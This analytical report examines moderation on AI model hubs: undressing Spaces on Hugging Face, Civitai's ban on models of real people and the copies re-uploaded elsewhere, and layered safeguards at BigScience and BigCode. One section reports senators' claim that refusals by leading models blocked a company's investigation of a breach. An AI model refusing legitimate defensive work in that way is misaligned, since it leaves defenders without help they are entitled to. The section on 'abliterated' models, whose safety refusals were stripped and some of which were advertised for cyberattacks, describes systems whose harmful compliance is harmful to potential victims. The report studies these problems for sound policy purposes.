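But popular editing Spaces are much more alike than this suggests. Bouchaud and Faddoul found that 83% of the 55 most "trending" ones used Gradio, an open-source toolkit for building demos. Almost any Gradio demo accepts requests from other programs through a standard interface, so Hugging Face could test most of these Spaces automatically even if it couldn't filter their traffic.

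Bouchaud and Semenzin announced on 5 August that AI Forensics had built a prototype to demonstrate this. The approach in the technical note combines two checks that open-source software can already do. One detects sexual content in the output image, and the other compares the face in that image with the face in the input picture. If the image is sexual and the face still matches, the Space can probably undress a real person. The face comparison is needed because Hugging Face's rules depend on consent and may allow explicit pictures of invented people.

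Bouchaud and Faddoul concede that their method has several weaknesses. Any threshold for how similar two faces must be to count as a match is somewhat arbitrary. A nudity detector can miss degrading images in which the victim stays dressed, which some visitors to the decoys had requested. The method also can't catch a tool that generates images of a celebrity from a name alone, because there is no uploaded face to compare.

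The prototype found "multiple" Spaces that could undress people. Bouchaud and Faddoul don't report how many it found, how many it tested, or its error rates. Those rates would matter more as moderation improved. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a detector catches 90% of the Spaces that can undress people and wrongly flags 10% of those that can't.

| Out of 1,000 Spaces | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
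|---|---|---|---|
| 700 can undress people | 630 | 30 | 95% |
| 50 can undress people | 45 | 95 | 32% |

At first, staff could act on nearly every flag. Once most authors had added filters, two-thirds of the flags would be mistakes, and staff would need to check each one before taking a Space offline.

Hugging Face and AI Forensics can therefore both be right. The prototype shows that Hugging Face could search for unsafe Spaces without waiting for complaints and ask their authors to add a filter, but it does not show that anyone could filter every prompt on the site. Authors might remove the filter after passing the test, so Hugging Face would need to repeat the test whenever a Space's code changed. An author who recognised the test picture and blocked only that picture would be harder to deal with.

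### Senator Hassan's questions

Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the committee, sent the letter to Hugging Face two days after the audit. She asked what review a Space went through before it became public, how someone depicted in a fake could notify the company, and which responsibilities belonged to the host, the demo's operator and the model's developer. She also asked whether Hugging Face had ever tried filtering and exactly what had prevented it from working.

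Hassan also asked Hugging Face how many Spaces and other tools it had identified as capable of producing NCII, and how many it had removed or otherwise acted against. Answers to these two questions would help most with estimating what moderation misses. They would leave out tools that Hugging Face hadn't found, but they would give outsiders a first idea of how many it finds and what it does about them.

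Hassan asked for answers by 20 August 2026, but neither side appears to have published any. The letter is only a request, so European authorities may have a better chance of getting the figures. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that after the audit, France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content online.

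### Language models that no longer refuse

Everyone in the dispute over undressing tools agrees that making sexual images of real people without their consent is wrong, and Hugging Face's rules forbid it. There is no such agreement about language models modified to remove their refusals, which users upload under labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated". These models will usually answer requests that the original developer trained the model to refuse, whether for ransomware or for a violent scene in a novel.

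Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with such labels in July 2026, about one in 450 on the site, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for Transformer (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Stokel-Walker doesn't say who counted the models. Many may be duplicates, since users often repackage such models, and the count would miss altered models without a label.

Some of the 6,500 may not break the site's rules, so they can't all be counted as material that moderators missed. The rules forbid models designed to break into systems, disrupt them or write malicious code. Removing a model's refusals makes it more likely to do these things when asked, but doesn't prove that anyone designed it for that purpose.

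The one removal Stokel-Walker found was in early October, when Hugging Face took down an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber work. GLM-5.3 is a powerful open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In November, the same uploader still had another altered version on the site, under a more neutral name and behind a form that asked users to accept conditions. Other uploaders were still advertising models for cyberattacks, and the creators of one claimed to have tested it by producing working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

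A single unexplained removal is weak evidence of policy, because staff may have acted on a complaint about that page and never seen the others. But if they removed it because of the name, an uploader can avoid removal by choosing a less conspicuous name.

### The case for hosting them

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals, calls safety training "censorship" and argues that taking it out merely turns a model into "an answering machine". On this view, the person who misuses an answer is responsible. Refusals also stop people with good reasons for asking, because a model usually can't distinguish a criminal from a novelist or a security tester.

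Such refusals have also affected Hugging Face. In an August letter to the Trump administration, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (U.S. Senate, 2026), five Democratic senators wrote that a company breached by an OpenAI model had to turn to a Chinese model because refusals by leading US models got in the way of its investigation. CyberScoop's report on the letter calls the breach the Hugging Face hack. Someone investigating a break-in has to show a model the attacker's code and ask what it does, which can look like preparing an attack.

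This is good evidence that refusals can hurt defenders at the worst moment. It is weaker evidence for hosting models that refuse almost nothing, because the senators don't say that anyone had removed the Chinese model's refusals. An ordinary model that was less cautious about security work may have been enough. Defenders can also apply to the vetted programmes run by OpenAI and Anthropic, but a company under attack can't wait days for approval, and some applicants aren't eligible.

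There is evidently a market for models that refuse less. In late summer, a startup called Abliteration launched an altered version of GLM-5.3 for security testing, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (商傳媒, 2026). The company says its model still won't write sexual material about children or text about self-harm. A developer can therefore loosen a model for security work without removing every limit, although someone with the weights could remove the rest.

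### The case against

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that a public collection of these models is "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Woodward accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he objects to supplying models with the safeguards already removed to everyone else, including people who would never have managed it or bothered to try. Gates and removals are most likely to stop this same group.

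The argument gets stronger as open-weight models improve. An altered version of a weak model may answer a request for help attacking a bank but get most of the answer wrong. In September, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 had written working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 72% of the time. The real rate is probably lower because repeated attempts on the same flaw are not independent. Updated browsers should also be safe from known flaws. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, though that is no reason to dismiss its test results.

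George Kurtz, the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, described the result as frontier capability "available to anyone, regardless of intent". Critics of Abliteration have made a similar complaint about selling such models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, objected that American companies were commercialising dangerous capabilities without any oversight. Much of the decision falls to the hubs because, as of early September, no US federal policy required developers to build particular safeguards into their models, and the government's voluntary pre-release safety checks did not cover open-source models.

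Even people who know the technique well disagree about what a hub should do. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research helped explain why refusals are so easy to remove, told Stokel-Walker about feeling "a bit torn".

### Where a hub could draw the line

A hub could choose among at least three rules, and each requires moderators to check something different.

| Rule | What moderators check | Main drawback |
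|---|---|---|
| Remove models advertised for attacks | The name and description | Uploaders can reword the page |
| Remove every model without refusals | Its answers to a set of harmful requests | Defenders, researchers and writers lose useful models |
| Restrict only those that are also good at attacks | Its answers, plus tests of its hacking ability | Testing is expensive, and staff must decide how much ability is too much |

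The third rule fits the danger best because it would leave thousands of weak models alone and concentrate on the few that could help someone do serious damage. Hugging Face could do less testing by relying on published tests of the original model, since removing refusals mainly changes which requests a model answers and adds little to its abilities. Staff could ask for manual approval of downloads before removing a model, which would let security teams keep using it.

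The first rule is closest to what Hugging Face seems to have applied in October, but a model advertised for "offensive security" may have an entirely lawful purpose, because the term is also the ordinary name for authorised break-in tests. The amount that moderation has missed also depends on the rule. Stokel-Walker's article identifies a handful of models whose pages openly advertise cyberattacks, but the number would be in the thousands if the rule covered every model without refusals.

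## What happens after a platform removes a model?

When a hub removes a model, anyone who already has the file can upload it elsewhere, as happens with leaked copies of gated models. The largest known example began in May 2025, when Civitai banned all models made to depict real people.

### Civitai before the ban

Civitai had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million monthly visitors in November 2024, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). Uploaders could tag a model "Celebrity", which made models of real people easy to find and count. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted 34,439 models with this tag, which people had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Some depicted little-known people, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

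Hawkins and colleagues looked more closely at about 2,000 models of real people on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% of which depicted women. Civitai's rules prohibited sexual images of real people but allowed models that could make them, as long as the sample images on the page weren't explicit. Uploaders tended to hint at this use rather than state it. About 15% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy", while only 0.1% were tagged "nsfw" (not safe for work).

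Users could also post a "bounty", an offer to pay for a model or image that didn't exist yet. Ghosh and colleagues found that 323 of the 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025 were for models or images of a real person. Tips brought in little by comparison, about $1,500 for all the "Celebrity" models together, so most uploaders must have had other reasons for sharing them.

### Pressure from payment companies

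Civitai had tolerated repeated critical press coverage, but it couldn't easily operate without card payments. In April 2025, under pressure from payment processors, it banned several kinds of sexual content, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. It also stopped people earning money from content that depicted real people, and made that content harder to find. Civitai lost its card processor despite these changes, and 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that card payments would stop on 23 May.

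On 22 May, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced that the platform would remove all models and images of real people, including innocent ones. The ban covered fan art of film characters if the actor was recognisable. Civitai cited the Take It Down Act, signed that week, and the EU's AI Act. It also said it had to make the change to continue talks with specialist payment companies, and planned to do so by the end of the week. It was working on ways to verify consent, it said, which might let some of these models return.

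Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to data that Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich gave to 404 Media. This is more than the Oxford count, probably because uploads had continued (users added almost 2,400 in December 2024) and because some models lacked the "Celebrity" tag. In an update to their press release, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025), Hawkins and colleagues welcomed the ban and said it would remove every model they had analysed.

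Many Civitai users moved their models to TensorArt, a similar hub. In July, TensorArt also "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models, again because of payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

### The copies on Hugging Face

Some users had started organising an archive on the chat service Discord earlier in May, and they sped up when Civitai announced the ban. By mid-July, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. The Discord channel had hundreds of members, some of whom shared software for copying models in batches.

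The copies had uninformative names, so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity didn't bring them up. People found them through a separate index of deleted models. 404 Media's reporter could trace them because Wagner and Cetinic had recorded each deleted model's name, old address and hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents.

The 5,000 copies are about a tenth of the models Civitai deleted, but they may have met much more than a tenth of the demand. In the Oxford data, the 100 most popular of the 34,439 models accounted for nearly 10% of all downloads, and archivists had good reason to save popular models first. The reporter may also have missed some copies.

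More than a week after 404 Media's report, the models were still online. Transformer then sent Hugging Face links to those it had reviewed, and the company removed only some. Those left up included a video model of an actress, with a description that referred to a film released when she was 15. A few accounts had uploaded much of the material, and Hugging Face hadn't banned any of the prolific uploaders that Transformer checked. In a brief further search, Transformer found many more sexual deepfake models from the same people. Hugging Face's head of communications said its team was always working to identify such content, and asked people to report it.

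This approach leaves outsiders to find each new batch. Hugging Face seems to have done much the same with language models for cyberattacks, removing one marketed for that purpose but leaving many others up, as Stokel-Walker found.

### Searching eight hubs

In *Monet* (September 2026), Wang, Xu and Lin studied copying on a larger scale. They read the rules of seven hubs for image models, including Civitai and Hugging Face, and derived 99 search terms from every use that at least one hub prohibits or restricts. They used these terms to search the seven hubs and an archive site that lists models from other hubs and links to copies of the files.

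The search returned 42,906 possible models. OpenAI's GPT-5 screened their pages and kept the 28,948 models that clearly generated images from text. It then selected the 23,947 whose pages it classified as advertising a restricted use. This total counts each version of a model and each copy on another hub separately.

Two experts checked GPT-5's final judgements on a random sample of 500 models. They found that 88.19% of its labels were correct (precision) and that it found 93.72% of what they found (recall). If both rates applied to whole models across the full set, about 2,800 of the 23,947 would be mistakes, and GPT-5 would have missed about 1,400 others. In one case, it misread a warning against using a model for political manipulation as an offer to help with it.

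The recall figure doesn't cover models that the keyword search missed, so Wang and colleagues describe their total as a lower bound. An uploader who keeps restricted terms off the page may escape both the search and GPT-5. But a broad definition of harm also inflates the total, as the four largest categories and two of the most serious ones show. A model can belong to several categories.

| Advertised use | Models | Share of total | Hubs that restrict it, out of seven |
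|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised poses, angles or props | 17,499 | 73% | 3 |
| Explicit nudity or fetishes | 9,623 | 40% | 4 |
| Copying protected characters or other intellectual property | 9,065 | 38% | 7 |
| Realistic sexual content | 5,934 | 25% | 3 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 1,105 | 4.6% | 5 |
| Likenesses of real people | 935 | 3.9% | 7 |

Wang and colleagues call all these models "harmful", but neither Civitai nor Hugging Face restricts the largest category. Many of the models therefore complied with their hub's rules, and their presence there doesn't mean moderation failed.

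The study is also weak evidence of what happened to the models Civitai deleted. Its search terms came from the hubs' rules, so they were more likely to find a page that mentions deepfakes than one that gives only an actor's name. GPT-5 also had particular trouble recognising real people, especially under aliases or uncommon names. The true number of models of real people could be many times 935.

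### How much copying the study found

Three of the study's percentages are easy to misread because each has a different base.

| Published figure | What it is a share of | A useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 40.76% copied from another hub | All 23,947 models | 9.2% without the archive site |
| 11.99% still available after a ban | The archive's 8,318 models | 4.2% of all 23,947 |
| 80.47% with no card or an empty one | 942 Hugging Face repositories holding files for the archive | 62.00% with no card at all |

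The 40.76% figure is high mainly because it includes the archive, where every model is a copy. On the other seven hubs, 1,442 of 15,629 models were labelled as copies. Counting any unlabelled copies would raise the overall figure. Some hubs copy popular models, usually from Civitai, to expand their catalogues.

Developers also spread their own models across hubs. In 8.74% of the 23,947 cases, the description linked to the same model on another hub. Other developers try to prevent copying, and four filled their pages with politically sensitive Chinese phrases, partly so that hubs with strict moderation might delete unauthorised copies.

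The study's abstract applies the 11.99% to all the restricted models, but its main text applies it only to those in the archive. Wang and colleagues found 997 models in the archive that had disappeared from Civitai and treated them all as banned, though uploaders may have deleted some themselves. Neither 11.99% nor 4.2% is the chance that a banned model survives, because calculating that would require the total number of models the hubs had banned.

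The 80.47% figure helps explain why copies can stay on Hugging Face for so long. The company relies heavily on user reports, and a page with no description gives visitors no reason to report it. Only 11.68% of these repositories had the "Not For All Audiences" label. But missing cards are so common on the site that a missing card alone isn't enough to identify an archive copy.

The size of a repository is a better clue. More than a third of the 942 repositories held over 100 model files each, and two of them held the same 9,982 files. Staff would still need to check the files before deleting them, because only 365 of those 9,982 matched models in the study, and many of the others may have been harmless.

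### The surge of 24 April 2025

More of the models in the study date from April 2025 than from any other month. The archive accounts for 62% of that month's models, and 79% of those appeared there on 24 April, the day after Civitai announced its first set of new rules.

Wang and colleagues call this a "migration" and suggest that the new rules may have influenced where developers published. More likely, archivists copied Civitai's models in bulk, since independent developers are unlikely to have all moved on the same day. Developers also did not leave Civitai, where the number of new restricted models barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. The date could also be when the archive imported part of Civitai's catalogue.

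Archivists may have copied many models four weeks before Civitai banned models of real people. Tightening a hub's rules in stages is fairer to uploaders, but it also gives archivists time to prepare.

### What removal still achieves

No one appears to have published download figures for the same models before and after removal. The study found an average of 23,023 downloads per model on the archive and 1,549 on Civitai, but this doesn't establish that removal increases downloads, because it isn't clear that the archive counts its own downloads. The archive lists the study's most popular model, with 19 million downloads, from another hub, SeaArt, so that number may have come from there. That model alone adds nearly 2,300 to the archive's average.

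The Oxford data are a rough baseline for a better comparison. Before the ban, Civitai's "Celebrity" models averaged about 570,000 downloads a month. The 197 models of real people that Hawkins and colleagues found on Hugging Face had about 78,000 a month, but their search covered only two families of image models and excluded models with few downloads. The two hubs also report downloads over different periods. If Hugging Face published download counts for the re-uploaded files, outsiders could estimate how much of Civitai's traffic had followed them.

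Even without those figures, removal fairly clearly made the models harder to come across. Millions of people visited Civitai every month, and anyone could browse its "Celebrity" tag. After the ban, someone looking for a particular model on Hugging Face needed to know that a separate index existed. The index showed sample images and linked to the files, so anyone who found it could easily get a copy.

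Using the copies may not be much harder either. People who download a model need suitable software and a fairly powerful computer, but Wang and colleagues found that two companies let customers run 3,930 of the restricted models on the companies' servers. About 1,500 of these came from the archive's listings. Wang and colleagues don't say how many depicted real people or had been banned elsewhere.

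In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue that such obstacles reduce harm even when they can't prevent it. A few hubs distribute most of the specialised models, so one hub's decision can affect many people. Their argument is plausible for casual misusers, who may give up when a search finds nothing. The Civitai case doesn't prove it, because nobody knows how many fewer images people made after the ban.

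Removing a model also achieves less when people can get the same result another way. Wang and colleagues asked 170 of the restricted models and 18 of the general models underlying them to produce harmful images, and another AI model rated the images' harmfulness from 1 to 5. The general models averaged 3.07, and the restricted models averaged 3.42 on their intended uses. Part of this small difference may come from the prompts, since the general models' average covered every category.

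An adapter for a particular person adds more, because a general image model may not be able to depict that person accurately. But making one can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. Some people don't need an adapter. Stan reported that most of the image-editing models AI Forensics tested would undress a woman in an uploaded picture.

Civitai's ban on models of real people probably did more to reduce the supply of new models than to make existing ones unavailable. The site had been receiving thousands of these models a month, and people could earn bounties there for making more. The archive can preserve old models, but all of its models in the study came from other hubs. Adapters also go out of date, because each one generally works only with the family of image models it was made for.

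Developers who take orders outside the hubs are harder to stop. Wang and colleagues traced 668 of the restricted models to what appeared to be a single business, which mainly made pornographic models and models of copyrighted characters. It took orders through an online form and displayed 914 completed commissions in a shared document. If a hub removed its models, the business would lose some advertising but could still take orders.

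### Shared lists of removed files

Hubs could make removal more effective by sharing the hashes of files they have removed, as Wang and colleagues suggest. A hub would calculate the hash of each new upload and compare it with the shared list, much as child-protection groups do with known abuse images.

Matching file hashes would reveal an exact copy of a removed model even if it had a meaningless name and an empty card. Hugging Face could begin with Wagner and Cetinic's data, which include a hash for each model that Civitai deleted. Checking hashes at upload would also catch copies sooner than waiting for a complaint. Hawkins and colleagues write that Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making child sexual abuse material, and they found no models on the site for producing photorealistic images of minors.

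However, any change to a file changes its hash completely, even if someone only converts it to another format. Hubs could compare the weights themselves to find altered copies, but this would take more computing power and might produce false matches. A list of hashes also can't identify a new adapter that someone has trained on the same photographs.

Hubs would also disagree about what belongs on the list. The deleted models that 404 Media found on Hugging Face included two of Vladimir Putin, which another hub might want to allow because people could use them for satire. Each entry would therefore need to include the original hub's reason for removing the file. A hub could then block child sexual abuse material automatically and have staff review most other matches.

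A shared list would also spread mistakes. If hubs filled it with GPT-5's judgements from the study, about one entry in eight could be wrong, and every hub might block a harmless model at once. Developers would need a single place to appeal, and every hub would have to act on the result. Hubs would also have to keep the list private, or people could use it to find banned models.

The archive is unlikely to take part, since it publishes no content policy or takedown procedure. But it depends on other sites to store many of the files. In the study, 2,099 of its models, about a quarter, had copies on Hugging Face, which could delete those copies without the archive's cooperation. Only 424 accounts had uploaded the copies, few enough for staff to review one by one.

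## Do the layers make up for one another's failures?

Many copies of banned models on Hugging Face have no card, no warning label and an uninformative name, so several safeguards are missing from the same page. BigScience and BigCode, two research projects that Hugging Face helped to lead, tried to make their safeguards support one another. They are a favourable test of that approach because the people releasing the models wanted the safeguards to work.

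### BLOOM

BigScience wanted people from the language communities its model BLOOM covers to be able to examine it, whatever their location or affiliation. It therefore made the weights broadly available and relied on a model card and a behavioural-use licence to discourage misuse. According to *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Talat and colleagues, 2022), writing the card made the team work through likely misuses and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The team then drew on the card, participants' views, scientific evidence and the draft EU AI Act to list the uses the licence forbids.

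The team first considered a non-commercial licence. It dropped the idea because it couldn't define commercial use, and because whether a use was commercial often had little to do with how dangerous it was. Harassing an ex-partner makes no money, for example, and a company selling a translation tool may harm nobody.

Basing the licence on the card makes the two consistent, but if the team failed to foresee a harmful use while writing the card, the licence would probably omit it too. Testing could reveal some of what the team missed, and the project ran an open call for tests in many languages. Jernite and colleagues warn that their bias tests can expose serious problems but can't show that a model is free of them.

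They intended the card to be a "living document" that would change as people learned more about the model. But the same article announced that the collaboration of about 1,000 people was winding down in its current form, and encouraged others to continue its work. Unlike a licence, which stays in force without further effort, a card goes out of date unless someone has the time to update it.

### BigCode's terms and filters

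BigCode relied more on gating. Users who download its training dataset, The Stack, share an email address and agree to keep their copies up to date. In the *Dataset Card for The Stack*, the maintainers promise to email them when a new version comes out. The gate therefore gives the maintainers a mailing list for recalling data, which they wouldn't have if anyone could download the dataset anonymously.

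StarCoder, the model trained on this data, had a similar gate. Gorwa and Veale (2024) explain in *Moderating model marketplaces* that having users click to accept the terms also strengthens the licence, since terms users have actively accepted are generally easier to enforce than terms posted on a website.

BigCode used a stricter gate for a smaller dataset of 12,000 code samples in which crowd workers had marked names, passwords and other personal information. Researchers need the maintainers' approval to get it. BigCode used the samples to train a program that finds such details, and masked the ones it found in StarCoder's training data, but some will have slipped through. The program's F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are right with the share of real cases it finds, was 90%.

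For the next model, StarCoder2, BigCode also scanned the training data for malware. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that this removed 59,442 of 654 million files (0.009%). Hugging Face argued in its submission to the NTIA that removing known malware makes a model harder to adapt for misuse. It added that restricting access to collections of harmful data would be a further layer, because people need such data to adapt a model for misuse.

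A filter like this works even if nobody reads the card or respects the licence. But the number of files removed doesn't show how much worse the model became at writing malware, and a determined user could train it on malware from elsewhere.

Later releases may not keep the same protection. Hugging Face published a successor, The Stack v3, in 2026. In the dataset card, the company lists no malware scan among its cleaning steps and warns that the dataset may contain malicious code.

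### Programmers who asked BigCode to remove their code

BigCode built a search tool called "Am I in The Stack" that shows programmers which of their GitHub repositories are in the dataset. They can then ask BigCode to remove some or all of them from the next version. The first nine people to ask had 299 repositories between them, according to *SantaCoder* (2023). Of these, 161 had never been in the dataset because they lacked a suitable licence, and BigCode removed the other 138.

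| Version | Requests covered | What BigCode removed |
|---|---|---|
| The Stack v1.1 | The first 9 people | 138 repositories |
| The Stack v1.2, used for StarCoder | 44 people by the time of training | Their repositories (no count given) |
| The Stack v2.0.1, used for StarCoder2 | 91 users and organisations | 1,561 repositories, containing 22,066 files |
| The Stack v2.1.0 | Those made before 9 April 2024 | No count given |
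| The Stack v1.3 | Those made before 29 July 2026 | No count given |

These are small numbers for such a large dataset, but they don't show that most programmers consented, because many had probably never heard of The Stack. BigCode interviewed people and held workshops, with 50 participants in all, and nobody interviewed wanted to opt out. However, it found them through research organisations and open data events, where people are likely to favour sharing. Some of those who did opt out thought it unfair to use their code without payment, or wanted BigCode to ask permission first. Others were embarrassed by the quality of their code.

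An opt-out can also miss copies. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that anyone may copy openly licensed code into another repository, where it stays when the original author opts out. Only a repository's owner can opt it out, so other contributors to a shared project have to persuade the owner to do it. In the forum thread *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a contributor to the NixOS software project asked that someone with enough authority opt out the whole organisation.

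The biggest problem was delay. On its *Datasets* page, BigCode says it plans to update The Stack every three months and promises to stop distributing the dataset in its current form if it can no longer maintain it. Version 1.2 covered requests made up to 9 February 2023. The next version in that series, 1.3, didn't appear until the summer of 2026, more than three years later.

BigCode did act on opt-out requests in the separate v2 series during that time. But a user who followed the original dataset's terms and always kept its latest version would still have had the code of everyone who opted out after February 2023. The maintainers had users' addresses from the gate, and the terms required users to update, but there was no new version to send them.

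According to BigCode's *The Stack v2*, StarCoder2 was trained on version 2.0.1, so requests first covered by version 2.1.0 came too late for the model. In *Legal issue(s)*, a report on the dataset's page, arborelia complained about this and said that Hugging Face was still distributing the older version with arborelia's code in it. Another user replied that they would leave the code out of their own training run, though nobody could have required them to.

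AverseABFun wrote in *Legal issue(s)*, another report on The Stack, that someone's removal request had gone unanswered for over a year. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how many requests BigCode left waiting.

### When one layer relies on another

Passing a complaint from one layer to another helps only if the second layer acts on it. When a programmer used Hugging Face's report button to object that The Stack included code with no open licence (valknight, in *Legal issue(s)*), the reply was a link to BigCode's opt-out form. This was reasonable, since the form could deal with the request more precisely than blocking the whole dataset. But valknight had asked for distribution to stop until the code was gone, and the form doesn't do that because removals appear only in the next version.

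Moderators also depend on cards and licences. Hugging Face's rules direct its staff to consider where a model came from, how its developers have handled it and how people have used it. A card is often the easiest place to find the first two. The rules also forbid content that violates an applicable licence, so staff can enforce a developer's conditions even if the developer would never go to court.

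Hugging Face removed models that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice. Its staff cited a clause in the voice software's homemade licence that prohibited "religious and political activities". The company later said that the rightsholder had requested the removal. Gorwa and Veale couldn't establish whether there had been official pressure.

A hub can remove a file that breaches its licence faster than a developer can sue. But the Xi case shows how a hub can end up enforcing someone else's vague rule against satire that its own policy might have allowed. Thousands of licences may apply on the same site. Gorwa and Veale argue that when developers leave enforcement to the platform, licences become a form of moderation that costs more, is less consistent and covers fewer cases.

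Neither Jernite and colleagues nor Hughes and colleagues report anyone enforcing the BLOOM or StarCoder licences, but both groups wrote around the time the models were released, when there had been little chance to detect a breach.

Hugging Face may ask the owner of a reported model to gate it, so gating can be a penalty as well as a precaution. During the dispute over GPT-4chan, staff looked for a gate or a licence that would limit the model to research, but couldn't find one. A gate is a useful middle option only when the hub or the owner can tell good applicants from bad ones.

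### One cause, several failures

On a hub, the uploader writes the card, chooses the licence, decides whether to gate the files and gets the first chance to answer a report. This is efficient when the uploader is honest, but one who wants to evade the rules can weaken all three layers at once by leaving the card blank, skipping the gate and using a meaningless filename. Users then see no terms, visitors have no reason to report the page, and moderators have little evidence of the model's purpose.

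Civitai's rules in 2023 had the same weakness. According to Gorwa and Veale, a human checked new images made with a model if the model was marked as representing a real person or a minor. The uploader normally applied that mark, and someone making illegal images was unlikely to do so.

A hub can also undermine its own safeguards. In 2024 Civitai introduced Vault, private storage that let users keep access to a model after the site had deleted it, so they didn't need an outside archive.

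Shared lists of removed files and automated tests of Spaces don't depend on the uploader's cooperation, so they still work when the card is blank. They also miss some things.

With a well-meaning developer like BigCode, the layers are more likely to fail together because of a lack of time. When the updates stopped, the removal form, the duty to update and the promised emails all became less useful, although each was sensibly designed.

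### Three layers and two kinds of misuser

A calculation with invented numbers shows why adding layers can achieve less than expected. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model, 900 of them casual and 100 determined. Each of three layers stops 60% of the casual misusers who reach it, but only 5% of the determined ones.

| | Casual misusers left | Determined misusers left | Total left | Share stopped by this layer | Determined share of those left |
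|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | – | 10% |
| After one layer | 360 | 95 | 455 | 54.5% | 21% |
| After two layers | 144 | 90 | 234 | 48.5% | 39% |
| After three layers | 58 | 86 | 143 | 38.8% | 60% |

The first layer stops 54.5% of people. If each layer stopped that share independently, $0.455^3$, or 9.4%, would get past all three, but 14.3% do. About 60% of those who get through are determined people.

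The simple estimate is too low because it treats everyone as average. Let $q$ be a person's chance of getting past one layer, which is 0.4 for casual misusers and 0.95 for determined ones. The share who get past three such layers is the average of $q^3$, and this is never smaller than the cube of the average:

$$E[q^3] \ge (E[q])^3$$

The two are equal only if everyone has the same chance. The more people differ, the more misleading an average success rate becomes.

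The table also shows that a good layer can look bad if it comes last. All three layers are equally effective against any given kind of person, but the third stops only 39% of those who reach it, because the first two have already stopped most of the people it works on. A hub that judged its moderators by that percentage might wrongly conclude that they were doing poor work.

A fourth layer of the same kind would stop about 39 more people, but only four of them would be determined misusers. A layer that stopped half of the determined misusers but no casual ones would stop 43. Keeping the model on a server and checking users' identities might come closer to this second kind of layer, though it would burden honest users.

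The example is generous in assuming that a card stops 60% of casual misusers, since it probably stops very few people who intend harm. If it stops nobody, only two layers are working and 23.4% get through.

It also assumes that everyone has to face every layer. Suppose instead that each person has a 20% chance of finding a mirror with no safeguards before reaching the original page. The share who get the model is then

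$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.143 = 0.315$$

or 31.5%, more than twice as many as before. Adding layers to the original page could never bring this below 20%.

### How to test layers together

Evidence about a single layer can't show how much it overlaps with the others. Liang and colleagues' experiment with model cards didn't vary whether access to the models was gated. Wang and colleagues counted copies of restricted models but didn't measure how many people each obstacle deterred.

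Researchers could test two layers together with decoy Spaces like those AI Forensics used. They could randomly assign visitors to see a page of terms, a login requirement, both or neither. If the terms alone reduced sexual requests to 50% of the number made with neither layer, and the login alone reduced them to 40%, the two together would reduce them to 20% if they worked independently. A higher figure would mean that the two layers tended to stop the same people.

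The test would need a lot of visitors. With the numbers in the table, 23.4% of misusers would remain after two layers, compared with 20.7% if the layers were independent, and a few hundred requests would be too few to tell the two apart reliably. At the rate AI Forensics collected requests, about a thousand a week, a study lasting a few months might be enough. It would mostly measure casual misuse, since determined users can run an image editor at home.

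### Who should do the work?

The argument for layered safeguards doesn't require any single layer to be reliable. In the invented example, three weak layers reduce casual misusers from 900 to 58 and leave the model available to everyone else. According to Basdevant and colleagues, openness lets scientists reproduce one another's results, outsiders check systems for faults, and users keep private data on their own computers without depending on one supplier. Hugging Face adds that filters on closed services can block researchers acting in good faith.

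The critics' strongest complaint is about who has to make the layers work. Gorwa and Veale suggest that a gate collecting contact details that nobody verifies may be "friction theatre", and that it could move liability from the platform to the user. They also doubt that small developers have the resources or motivation to verify users themselves.

Opt-outs make work for people who never chose to take part. BigCode at first used only permissively licensed code, whose authors had at least agreed to some reuse. The Stack v3 also includes files for which Hugging Face found no licence. The people who wrote those files may not have given anyone permission to copy them, yet they have to discover the dataset and ask for removal.

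Hugging Face also distributes the full v3 corpus without masking personal information. Its page for *The Stack v3* warns that the files may contain passwords and access keys, and makes users responsible for redacting anything they derive from them. Researchers need a raw version to develop better filters, and all of it was already public on GitHub. But a programmer who once published a password by mistake now depends on the care of everyone who downloads the corpus. Hugging Face could instead require individual approval for access to the raw files, as BigCode did for its 12,000 marked samples, and leave the masked version open to all.

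Volunteers also do much of the work. Hughes and colleagues estimate that BigCode took the equivalent of six full-time employees for the length of the project, and that volunteers gave at least as much time again. Many people will help build a new model, but fewer will want to process removal requests three years later. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article about v3, says the dataset had gone "years without an update".

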